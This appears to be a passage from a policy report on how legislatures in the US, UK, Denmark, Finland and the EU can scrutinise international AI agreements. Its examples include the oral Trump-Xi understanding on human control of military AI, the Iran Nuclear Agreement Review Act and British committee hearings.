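The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is a hard test for the Act because, as VOA reported, it appeared in no written statement. Bessent's television account leaves its scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase might cover software that routes supplies, while the second might cover little more than the order to attack. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader still and does not mention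 armed forces.

The Act requires the State Department to report the understanding if it is legally binding. The Act also requires officials to put the substance of oral international agreements in writing. If it is unclear whether an oral arrangement is binding, the department's rules require officials to write it down before the department's lawyers decide. But a binding agreement normally needs precise terms and an intention to be bound, and there is no sign of either here. Officials told GAO that American agencies do not make oral international agreements, and they reported none during the audit period.

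If the understanding is non-binding, as seems much more likely, being oral may be enough to exempt it from the reporting duty. Congress required officials to write down oral *agreements* but did not mention oral non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service thinks the definition could arguably include them, but warns that courts might read the omission as deliberate, since Congress knew how to impose the duty. The department's rules do not address the question.

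If an oral understanding counts, officials would struggle to call this one insignificant, because it involves a foreign government and Bessent presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The rule about meeting outcomes would not excuse them from reporting it either, unless the White House published a record by 19 December.

The defence exemption is a more serious obstacle. Two presidents agreed on this policy, and a president needs no authority from the Pentagon to conduct diplomacy with a foreign leader. The State Department makes the same claim about non-binding instruments in its stock paragraph. But the exemption also covers instruments that officials *implement* under military authorities, and the Pentagon would have to carry out most of any promise about military decisions, so the executive could make a respectable argument that the exemption applies. The best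 precedent against that argument is the earlier political understanding on military AI, which the State Department reported even though armed forces would have to apply it.

If the Act applies, the State Department should report the understanding to Congress by 31 December 2026 and publish it by about 19 March 2027, unless the text is classified.

Four members of Congress can request the text of an agreement without waiting for the State Department to report it: the chair and the ranking member of each chamber's foreign affairs committee. In June 2026 these were James Risch and Jeanne Shaheen in the Senate, and Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks in the House. If one of them wrote to the Secretary of State on 7 December, the department would have to alert the responsible officials immediately, and those officials would have 15 days to hand over the text and an explanation of its legal basis. Congress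 could then receive the text before the end of the month.

The letter would settle the question of significance, but not the problems of oral form and military authority. Its author could deal with those by asking for three more things:

- Any note, agreed summary or other document that the two sides exchanged, since a written record would make it much harder to argue that no instrument exists.
- A decision from the department's lawyers on whether the understanding is binding, which should oblige officials to write it down first.
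- The legal authority on which the executive relies, so that officials who want to use the defence exemption have to claim it openly.

The Act also allows requests for any later documents that put the understanding into practice. The department has 30 days to supply them, though the Act exempts many that come from the armed forces. GAO found that the committees made no such requests during the audit period.

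The Act's definition includes instruments that are "under negotiation", so a member could send a letter now naming the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. The department would not have to hand over drafts, but officials could no longer decide that the final text was too minor to report.

If the department refuses, the Act provides no penalty. For several years in the late 1980s and mid-2000s, Congress barred spending on agreements that the executive had reported too late. A similar bar would have less effect here, because a promise to keep humans involved in decisions may cost nothing to carry out. Members could still ask about the understanding in a classified briefing.

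### An Iran-style law for AI

Congress sometimes writes a reporting law for a single negotiation. It passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015, two months before the United States and other powers concluded their nuclear deal with Iran. The law covered any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that committed the United States to act, "regardless of the form it takes" and whether or not it was binding. President Barack Obama therefore could not avoid the law by calling the deal a political commitment.

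The president had five days to send Congress the text of the deal with Iran, with all its annexes and related documents. The Secretary of State had to explain how the United States would verify that Iran was complying. Congress then had 30 days to review the deal, or 60 if it arrived during the summer, as it did. During the review, the president could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed on Iran. Members could pass a resolution against the deal, which the president could veto. Afterwards, he had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with it.

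Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 they needed to end debate and force a vote on their resolution, so the deal went ahead. The law had still given Congress two months of hearings and many documents. Members also wanted to see separate arrangements between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, but the administration said it did not have them. The House voted 245 to 186 that Obama had failed to comply with the law.

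The Iran law is still in force. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad. The administration reported the memorandum to Congress, but Hollis notes that it was unclear whether the administration did so under the Iran law or the Case-Zablocki Act. Only the Iran law gives Congress a period to review an agreement.

An AI version would need a similarly broad definition. It should also explicitly cover oral understandings and give officials a few days to write them down, since the Iran law assumes there is a text to send. It should drop the general exemption for defence and intelligence, and require sensitive documents to go to committees that can protect them. The Iran law's recipients included the intelligence committees, along with those for foreign affairs, finance and banking. For AI, Congress would want to add the armed services committees,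 and probably those that oversee technology.

The duty to explain verification would be particularly useful. Neither government has said how the Shenzhen understanding would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would be worth having a short report on how the United States could tell whether a Chinese commander had left a decision to a machine, even if the answer were that it could not.

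A waiting period would be harder to copy. It worked for Iran because the president needed to relax sanctions that Congress had written into law, so Congress could withhold permission. Trump needs no such permission to promise that humans will make military decisions. Congress would have more leverage over an agreement that relaxed export controls on chips, shared restricted test results or required new spending, and the law could forbid those steps until a review was over. For promises of restraint, Congress would have to settle for prompt notice. The law should also exempt urgent warnings, so that officials don't have to wait 30 days before telling Beijing that a dangerous model has escaped.

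Presidents would object to a reporting duty because the executive has claimed exclusive power over diplomatic relations, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far that power goes. Foreign leaders might also speak less freely if they knew that Congress would receive a record. But the law could require a report of a commitment's terms without requiring a transcript of the conversation. The terms could be written in a few sentences, and if the two governments could not agree on those, they probably had not agreed on much.

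The Iran law passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 because both parties wanted a say and Obama had stopped threatening a veto. The biggest difficulty with a law on AI agreements is political, since it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Letters under the Case-Zablocki Act need neither, so they are much more practical for now.

### Britain's reliance on ministers

British law does not require ministers to report non-binding instruments to Parliament. If a British prime minister reached the same understanding with Xi as Trump did, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 would not cover it, because the understanding would be neither written nor binding.

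In 1924, Ponsonby undertook that the government would publish treaties and tell the Commons about other commitments and understandings that might oblige the country to act. The 2010 Act put only the promise about treaties into law. For everything else, members depend on the policy Chapman described in April 2026, which lets ministers decide whether to tell Parliament.

Much of Britain's AI diplomacy falls under this policy. In April 2024, for example, the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding to develop tests for advanced AI models together. Ministers announced it, but they had no duty to lay it before Parliament. In contrast, the Case-Zablocki Act required American officials to consider whether the memorandum was significant enough to report to Congress.

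A British committee can ask a minister for the text of such a memorandum, as the American ranking member did over El Salvador, but it cannot cite a statute or enforce a deadline. The public register of significant non-binding instruments that the International Agreements Committee proposed in 2025 would help without delaying any agreement. It would have the same weakness as the American monthly report if ministers alone decided what was significant. Letting a committee chair add an instrument by writing to the Foreign Secretary would reduce that problem. The rules would also have to require ministers to write down understandings like the one in Shenzhen so that the register could include them.

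## Inquiries and hearings by subject committees

When no law requires ministers to report an agreement, legislators have to ask about it. In Britain, subject committees do most of the asking, and they can open an inquiry without waiting for a treaty or for the government's consent. Since 2023 they have often questioned ministers, officials and AI companies about international AI policy. They have learned a good deal about agreements governments had already made, but much less about those still under negotiation.

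### What a committee can demand

A Commons subject committee usually has 11 members, shared among the parties roughly in proportion to their seats, and the whole House elects its chair. Its job is to examine the "expenditure, administration and policy" of a department, in the words of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). It chooses its own inquiries, so it can examine a negotiation at the mandate stage. It invites written evidence from the public, questions witnesses (normally in open session), and publishes the transcripts along with its report.

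By convention, ministers reply to a report within two months. Their reply to one AI report of 14 September 2026, for example, was due by 14 November (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). A vague reply satisfies the convention. The Science and Technology Committee complained in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* that ministers responded to a report on digital government in October 2026 but declined to say which public bodies lacked basic data practices.

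Committees can also "send for persons, papers and records", but this power is limited. They can summon a private citizen who is in Britain, but not an MP or a peer, so ministers attend by convention. They also cannot order papers from a department headed by a Secretary of State. The whole House has to do that, by passing a motion called a humble address. MPs passed one in November 2017, when the government had no majority of its own, and ministers had to give the committee monitoring the Brexit talks their analyses of Brexit's economic effects. A government with a solid majority could usually defeat such a motion.

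Officials are even more constrained than ministers. Under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, they give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction, so a minister can decide how much an official may reveal about an unfinished negotiation. Parliament has never approved the guidance, but committees mostly work within it.

Witnesses who refuse to appear risk little. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to the Commons culture committee in 2018. The House formally admonished him the following April, and by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook several times turned down the same committee, which could not summon him while he was abroad. The heads of most frontier AI companies also live outside Britain.

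Delaying a meeting can hinder an inquiry almost as much as refusing one. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet AISI, whose evidence it considered central to an inquiry. Nearly two months later AISI offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

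### Matt Clifford after Bletchley

The Commons science committee questioned Matt Clifford on 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended. Clifford, a technology investor, had represented the prime minister in preparations for the summit and had two days left in the job. The transcript, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the best record of what a committee can learn from questioning an AI negotiator.

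The chair asked which points had been hardest to agree. Clifford declined to discuss "the content of negotiations" or what anyone had said in closed sessions, but he named three questions on which governments still disagreed: whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and modify, whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety problems, and what countries that build no frontier models should get from an agreement. He did not say which governments had taken which side. That is probably about as much as a negotiator can disclose in public, and it was enough for the committee to know what to ask before the next summit in South Korea.

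Clifford was more forthcoming about China. Press reports had suggested that Beijing refused to join the agreement on testing models before release. He said there had been no such dispute, because the organisers had always meant to limit the session on testing to "like-minded" countries. China's minister attended a parallel meeting about a scientific report. Nine companies signed up to the testing agreement: seven that had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, plus Mistral of France and Elon Musk's X.

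Dawn Butler, a Labour member, then asked whether any of it was binding. Clifford replied that the declaration was "not a treaty" and that companies could in theory "renege and walk away" from the testing deal the next day. He also said the government was still negotiating access agreements with three leading developers and had not asked for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had obtained access on terms that kept the testers' questions out of future versions of the models.

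Butler also asked for the presentations that government scientists had given at the summit, and offered to receive them in private. Emran Mian, the senior official beside Clifford, promised only to respond later.

The committee followed up on the testing deal in May 2024. It raised concerns about press reports that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that it asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The committee did a real service by checking a promise that nobody could enforce. But it had to rely on journalists to learn that the promise might have been broken, and a general election was about to dissolve the committee.

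### Two reports on Britain's international aims

On 25 February 2026, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who had just returned from an AI summit in India. They asked why Britain had not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" but said that the work required was extensive. He also said the government had not decided whether to extend the convention's obligations to all private companies (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). That decision will largely determine what ratification means in Britain, and MPs learned that it was still open while they could try to influence it.

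Another member, Lord Rook, got less of an answer when he raised rumours that Britain's pursuit of a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally and listed the other governments he had met.

He also told the committee that international discussion had moved from abstract, long-term dangers to harms people were already experiencing, and called this "a very helpful shift". Nine months later, the prime minister put loss of human control at the centre of Britain's G20 plans. Rapid advances in AI in between may explain the change well, but members can use the transcript to ask for an explanation.

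The committee's report in September was much less specific about diplomacy. Most of it concerned a new AI bill and a statutory oversight body. On international matters, it said Britain should keep a leading role at AI summits and seek to join agreements on AI safety, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Ministers could accept these recommendations without changing anything. In remarks included in the report, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused the government of lacking urgency, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

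In a July 2026 report on science diplomacy, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the government took an "opportunistic approach" to international agreements on science and technology, with "no coherent strategic framework" behind them. The committee wanted a clear framework for choosing partnerships, backed by delivery plans, according to its *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. The report revealed no negotiating position, but it raised the question of what Britain wants from these agreements when ministers were about to plan a G20 presidency. That same month, the new prime minister announced the abolition of the science department.

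### The companies' hearing and *Guardrails for Growth*

In September 2026 the business committee invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October. It gave them until 29 September to say whether they would come, and asked for written answers in advance. Members planned to ask about independent testing, compulsory incident reports and the international rules needed to prevent a "race to the bottom", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

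All four companies sent executives. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, whom a Commons committee could not have compelled to attend because he is a peer. OpenAI's witness said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough. Booth-Smith said the most immediate risks were in cybersecurity, but that models might also help people make biological or chemical weapons. The answers reported in LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* concern the companies' own models, not their dealings with governments.

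In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When the Liberal Democrat leader raised this at Prime Minister's Questions, Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help solve them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. According to other reports, the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

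Narayan announced on 12 October, the day before the hearing, that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he did not list every model, and that he credited "the conversations we've had" with the Americans for his confidence that testing would continue. There is no evidence that the hearing prompted the announcement.

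The episode suggests that company witnesses may be able to tell MPs what Washington asked of them when a British official cannot, because the Osmotherly Rules do not cover companies. Their accounts would need checking, since a company has reasons to present itself as willing and a government as the obstacle.

The business committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, is mostly about domestic law. It recommends a regulator separate from AISI with power to demand independent checks and stop dangerous training or releases. Its request about negotiations, though, is the most practical in any British report discussed here. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the report asks ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, naming their negotiating priorities, the ministers responsible and the milestones. It recommends that the objectives cover access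 to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, and that ministers assess the options for a treaty.

The committee asked for aims and dates, not for the concessions Britain would accept, so ministers may have less reason to object that publishing their priorities would weaken their negotiating position. Burnham has since announced several aims, so the list of responsible ministers may be the most valuable remaining item, because MPs could use it to decide whom to question.

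### The prime minister before the Liaison Committee

Burnham's appearance on 30 November 2026 produced more news about an ongoing negotiation than any other hearing. He told members his plan for the Manchester Compact and read out parts of a warning letter from AISI. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI published the letter the next day at his request. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he also admitted he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in the cabinet.

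He had come to announce most of this information. A prime minister starting a campaign for an international agreement wants publicity, and a televised committee provides it. He will probably disclose less in October 2027, with the text half agreed and one or two governments holding out. The United States may well be one of them. In a September post quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

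The Liaison Committee questions the prime minister two or three times a year, according to LabourList's *Starmer* (2025). At that rate it will have perhaps three more sessions before the Manchester summit, and each will also cover other subjects, such as hospitals and defence. Its advantage is that it questions the person who leads the negotiation and will chair the summit.

### What the 2026 reorganisation did to the science committee

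In July 2026 the government announced that it was abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its work went to the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, was still trying in August to get ministers to confirm where the teams would go.

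The Commons then rearranged its committees to match. The business committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and took over scrutiny of the enlarged department. The science committee lost "Innovation" from its name and kept a formal remit over only the Government Office for Science, as Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explains. That office gives scientific advice within government and does not run AI policy.

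| Subject | Where it sits in government | Commons committee that would normally examine it |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and AISI | Cabinet Office | Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs |
| AI regulation and research funding | Business department | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Online safety | Culture department | Culture, Media and Sport |
| Treaties and relations with other states | Foreign Office | Foreign Affairs |
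| Scientific advice | Government Office for Science | Science and Technology |

The table follows Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* in where it places AI strategy and AISI. The committee with the longest record on AI no longer has an AI department to examine, and AISI belongs to a department that the business committee does not lead on. Byrne's committee has nevertheless done most of the recent work. This is easier because Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so it is hard for him to tell a committee that AISI is someone else's responsibility.

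The science committee can still scrutinise the government under its narrower remit. It had a similar remit in October 2022, when it began the inquiry in which it later questioned Clifford, and its chair still sits on the Liaison Committee. But it no longer has a Secretary of State who is expected to appear before it regularly and whose budget it examines, and ministers from other departments can more easily decline its invitations.

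Ministers also had no obvious forum for discussing AI for much of the autumn. Burnham cut the number of cabinet committees from 12 to seven in September, and none of the seven had a specific brief for science or technology. His new AI Cabinet Committee gives ministers that forum, but no parliamentary committee has a matching remit.

### The Treasury's talks and the House Democrats' letter

In Congress, oversight of the US-China dialogue is split between committees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, answers mainly to the tax and finance committees: Ways and Means and Financial Services in the House, and Finance and Banking in the Senate. Any reportable agreement would instead go to the foreign affairs committees, which have little control over the Treasury's budget.

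On 18 September 2026, a week before the White House announced the dialogue, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led them with two colleagues. As members of the minority party, they could not call a committee hearing or issue a subpoena. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four requests, which the table compares with what the two governments had made public by late November.

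| Request | Announced outcome |
|---|---|
| Shared standards and red lines for AI safety | No shared standards; Bessent expected exchanges on testing, and the presidents reached an unwritten understanding on humans and military decisions |
| A standing crisis channel that also handles reports of anomalous events | A channel for incidents, without a definition of an incident |
| Measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties | Not among the main commitments |
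| Dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers | Not among the main commitments |

The second request came closest to what the governments announced, but that does not show that the letter influenced them. Officials were already planning the September meeting by July, and negotiators worried about AI accidents would probably think of a hotline without prompting from Congress.

The letter is more useful as a public standard for judging the meeting's result. In it, a group of legislators set out beforehand what they thought a good result would include, so they can now ask Bessent about the missing items. The letter also required no secret information.

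Interest in the talks extends beyond the foreign affairs committees. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat active on technology policy, argued that the dialogue should continue in the next Congress. Such support would have more influence if the relevant committees questioned Treasury and State Department officials together, which their chairs could arrange without a new law.

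### The case for a single AI committee

A single British committee on AI would solve several of these problems. It could hire and keep technical staff, track promises from one summit to the next, and send AISI one request for evidence instead of several. Dividing the work among committees also wastes ministers' time. On 8 July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee questioned Narayan about AI (*Oral evidence*, 2026) while the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned his Secretary of State about their department's work (*Oral evidence*, 2026). More seriously, no committee has a clear duty to follow the Manchester Compact, so each could reasonably assume that another is doing it.

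But spreading the work across committees has produced a wider range of questions. The human rights committee found out about the convention's scope, the science committee noticed the lack of a strategy, and the business committee asked for named ministers and milestones. A single committee might have pursued only one of these. It would also be easier for companies to influence, since they could concentrate on winning over a dozen people. Because AI now affects most departments, a committee with exclusive control of the subject would soon be arguing with the other committees over jurisdiction.

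A joint committee would avoid much of this if the other committees could still cover the subject. One existing model is the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which brings together peers and the chairs of several Commons committees. An AI version could include the chairs of the business, science and foreign affairs committees, and peers from the International Agreements Committee, who have experience of treaties. It would concentrate on international negotiations and leave domestic questions, such as AI in schools or hospitals, to the existing committees.

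In June 2026 the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee on spending for Britain's nuclear deterrent, whose members the prime minister would appoint, according to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise*. Ministers evidently accept that a sensitive subject can justify a dedicated committee. But copying that method of appointment for a committee on AI would be a mistake, because Burnham is leading the negotiation its members would examine.

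A joint committee needs the agreement of both Houses, and busy chairs might not attend. Commons committees can already work together more quickly by holding joint evidence sessions and inviting each other's members, as the human rights committee did when Onwurah joined its questioning of Narayan. That would be enough for a single hearing, but probably not for a year of talks about the Compact, because the same members would need to keep asking questions and remember the previous answers. With the summit due in November 2027, a joint committee seems worth setting up if Parliament can do so by the spring. Until then, the Liaison Committee could ask one existing committee to take the lead. The business committee is the obvious choice because it has already asked ministers for their G20 objectives.

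## Instructing and following negotiators while talks are under way

British committees can recommend aims for a negotiation, but ministers don't need their agreement before it starts. In Denmark and Finland, ministers often need a committee's agreement first. The European Parliament and the US Congress have less say at the start, but both may vote on the result, so negotiators have a reason to consult legislators during the talks.

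### Mandates in Denmark and Finland

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, was the first national parliament in Europe to require ministers to get a negotiating mandate from a committee, according to its publication *The European Affairs Committee*. The arrangement dates from March 1973, soon after Denmark joined what is now the EU. Written agreements between the committee and the government set out most of the details, and these agreements are easier to change than a law.

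Before national ministers meet in the EU's Council, the Danish government informs the committee about matters of considerable importance and asks for a mandate on those of major significance. The minister appears before the committee, normally on a Friday, and explains the proposal, what it would mean for Denmark and how far the government is prepared to go. After questions, the chair works out whether a majority opposes the minister. Each party's spokesperson counts for all the seats the party holds in the 179-seat parliament, so the minister gets the mandate unless parties with at least 90 seats object.

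The Danish procedure, like the British one for signed treaties, lets the government proceed unless a majority opposes it, but it applies before ministers have agreed to anything. It also constrains the government more, because Danish governments usually lack a majority of their own. A British government with a large majority could go through the same procedure without changing its position.

*Folketingets kontrol med regeringens politik i EU* (Folketingets Europaudvalg, 2016), the committee's brochure, counts about 50 proposed mandates a year and says that refusals are rare. In November 2014 the transport minister failed to get a mandate on EU rules for putting rail services out to tender. He got it in March 2015, after returning with answers about when Danish lines would be affected. More often, ministers adjust their position during the meeting, and officials in the early talks in Brussels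 keep in mind that the committee will have to accept the outcome. This influence is hard to measure, and the committee may overstate it. Still, at least one party opposed 29 of the 37 mandates proposed in 2014–15, so members evidently don't treat the meetings as a formality.

Denmark has had to move the mandate earlier because officials were settling more and more EU laws before ministers met, which left the committee discussing nearly final decisions. Since 2006 the government has had to seek its mandate before it fixes the Danish position. It may also need a new mandate if the proposal changes fundamentally during the talks.

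Most of the committee's meetings have been public since 2006, but it can meet in private if openness would hurt Denmark's position. The short summary published afterwards names the parties that objected but does not describe the mandate.

Finland's equivalent is the Grand Committee. If an EU proposal concerns something the Finnish parliament would otherwise decide, such as a law or a treaty, officials can state Finland's position only after parliament has given its opinion. The committee can give a minister written instructions, which are politically binding. A minister who departs from them must promptly explain why, according to the Parliament of Finland (2019).

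Finland's Grand Committee has a stronger right to information than its Danish counterpart. The Danish government decides which matters need a mandate, while the Grand Committee has a constitutional right to information on any EU matter. Finland's Foreign Affairs Committee has the same right over EU foreign and security policy. The trade-off is less openness, since Finnish committees normally meet in private, though they publish most documents afterwards. They can also order members to keep Finland's room for concessions confidential, usually until the talks are over.

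### Information and consent under Article 218

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU sets out how the EU makes agreements with other countries. The Council authorises the talks and can give instructions, the Commission usually negotiates, and the Council signs and concludes the agreement. The European Parliament does not approve the negotiating mandate, but the Council needs Parliament's consent for many agreements, including those with important effects on the budget and those in fields where the two institutions make laws together. Parliament has used this power to approve the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

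Parliament has no vote on agreements that concern only foreign and security policy, but Article 218(10) requires that it be "immediately and fully informed at all stages of the procedure".

Two cases tested that duty, over EU agreements with Mauritius and later Tanzania that let the EU's naval force hand over suspected pirates to them for trial. The Council informed Parliament of its decision on the Mauritius agreement more than three months after taking it (Peers, 2014). In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed with the Council that Parliament had no right to vote, but found that the Council had broken its duty to inform. The Court annulled the decision but kept its effects, so the transfers could continue.

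The Tanzania case, *Parliament v Council C-263/14*, ended the same way in 2016. The judges also made clear that the duty covers the negotiations themselves, including interim results, so the Council should have given Parliament the draft texts it had already sent to Tanzania. That rule is sensible for AI talks too. If Chinese officials have read a draft, an American or European government can't justify withholding it from legislators by saying it must hide its position from China. It would need another reason, such as keeping the text from criminals or a third country.

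The remedy is weak, however. Parliament waited two and a half years for the Mauritius ruling, and the agreement stayed in operation. A government that prefers to inform legislators late might be willing to risk such a ruling.

### Whether a veto brings information earlier

Emily Jones, a professor of public policy at Oxford, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee in May 2025 that a vote on the final text is "a game-changer". Her main evidence was the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which MEPs rejected in 2012. She said the Commission shared far more information afterwards because it wanted to avoid another defeat.

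Jones described this as the first use of Parliament's veto, but MEPs had already used it in 2010, and the order matters for her argument. Since the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury had been searching for terrorist funding in bank transfer messages carried by SWIFT, a company based in Belgium. On 30 November 2009, EU governments signed an interim agreement to let the searches continue. The Lisbon Treaty, which gave Parliament much wider powers of consent, took effect the next day. MEPs rejected the agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, ten days after it had begun to apply provisionally.

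The EU and the United States renegotiated the agreement, and MEPs approved the new version that July by 484 votes to 109. It required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request for data, and allowed an EU official to monitor searches in Washington. The veto delayed the agreement by about five months and improved its safeguards.

ACTA was a treaty on counterfeit goods and online piracy that the EU, the United States, Japan and others had been negotiating since 2008, mostly in secret. In March 2010, a month after the SWIFT vote, MEPs demanded the texts and threatened to go to court. The negotiators published a draft in April. In October, Parliament and the Commission adopted a framework agreement with detailed duties to share information about negotiations. Much of the improvement in access to information came two years before MEPs rejected ACTA, by 478 votes to 39 with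 165 abstentions.

SWIFT is therefore better evidence than ACTA that a veto gets Parliament information earlier. It is not conclusive, because the Lisbon Treaty also introduced the duty to inform Parliament at all stages. The pirate agreements help to separate the effect of the veto from that of the duty, because Parliament had the same right to information there but no veto, and the Council still informed it late. Security matters usually involve more secrecy, which may explain part of the difference, but Jones seems to be mostly right.

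Lorand Bartels, a Cambridge law professor who gave evidence beside her, thought that a government could share much more without giving Parliament a vote. Lord Hannay, for example, praised Britain's health department for keeping the Lords committee informed about talks on a pandemic agreement, through frank letters and a briefing from senior officials. But the committee strongly supported the government's aims, so the department risked little by being open. At an earlier session recorded by the International Agreements Committee, a witness recalled that ministers had engaged in detail when they needed Parliament's support to replace the EU's trade agreements after Brexit, but that there had since been setbacks.

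ACTA also shows that a parliament can reject an agreement even when its members have been kept informed. MEPs had been able to read a draft for two years, and most of those who voted disliked what was in it.

In March 2026, Parliament approved a revised framework agreement with the Commission by 446 votes to 100. The agreement sets stricter duties to inform and consult MEPs about international agreements (Wahl, *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement*, 2026). The Commission must also justify, as early as possible, any plan to apply an international agreement provisionally (European Commission, *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership*, 2026). Before the vote, the Council of the EU objected in a letter that listed international agreements first among the three most problematic points and also criticised the rules for sending Parliament classified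 information (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council, which instructs the negotiators, is not a party to the framework agreement, so MEPs can't use the agreement to obtain documents from it.

### Objectives and a fast vote in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but presidents conduct the negotiations. Since 1974 Congress has repeatedly passed temporary laws to reconcile the two, an arrangement known as trade promotion authority or "fast track". Congress sets objectives for the talks and requires the president to consult it. In exchange, it promises to vote by a deadline, without amendments and by simple majority, on the bill that puts an agreement into effect. Other countries can then make their final offer without worrying that Congress will rewrite the deal.

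The 2015 law, which covered agreements signed before July 2021, set this timetable:

- The president notified Congress at least 90 days before starting talks, and published detailed objectives 30 days before.
- During the talks, officials consulted the trade committees, and any member of Congress could read the negotiating texts, usually in a secure reading room.
- The president gave 90 days' notice of signing and published the text 60 days before.
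- Congress received the final text at least 30 days before the bill, and then had up to 90 days in session to vote. The House committee could use 45 of them.

Bartels pointed out that a president cannot change the objectives alone because they are written into legislation. They are also public, so voters can compare them with the result. But they may be out of date by the time talks begin, and Congress takes a long time to revise a law.

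Congress can withdraw its promise of a fast vote. President George W. Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia in April 2008 without the consent of House leaders. The House voted to suspend the deadline for its vote, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

Legislators can also get an agreement changed despite the ban on amendments. The United States, Canada and Mexico signed a new trade agreement in November 2018, the same month Democrats won control of the House. House Democrats withheld their support until the three governments strengthened the enforcement of labour rules and removed a clause protecting some expensive medicines from competition. The governments signed the changes in December 2019. Nine days later, the House approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41. Legislators won these changes after signature because they could credibly refuse to pass the bill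 and because the other two countries wanted the agreement enough to reopen it.

### How tied hands can help a negotiator

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parliamentary control can strengthen a government's negotiators, although governments often say it weakens them. Negotiators can more easily resist pressure for a concession if the other side believes parliament has barred them from making it.

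In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a government bargains with foreign governments at one table and with its own legislators and interest groups at another. He called the set of agreements that a country's domestic side would accept its "win-set". A smaller win-set can move the deal in that country's favour, but it also makes a deal less likely.

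Suppose two governments are negotiating how quickly each must report a serious AI incident to the other. Country A wants fast reports but would accept a deadline of up to 72 hours. Country B wants more time but would accept any deadline of at least 24 hours. For simplicity, assume they always settle on the midpoint of the range both can accept.

| Situation | Longest deadline A can accept | Shortest deadline B can accept | Result |
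|---|---|---|---|
| No legislative limits | 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| A's parliament will reject more than 36 hours | 36 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
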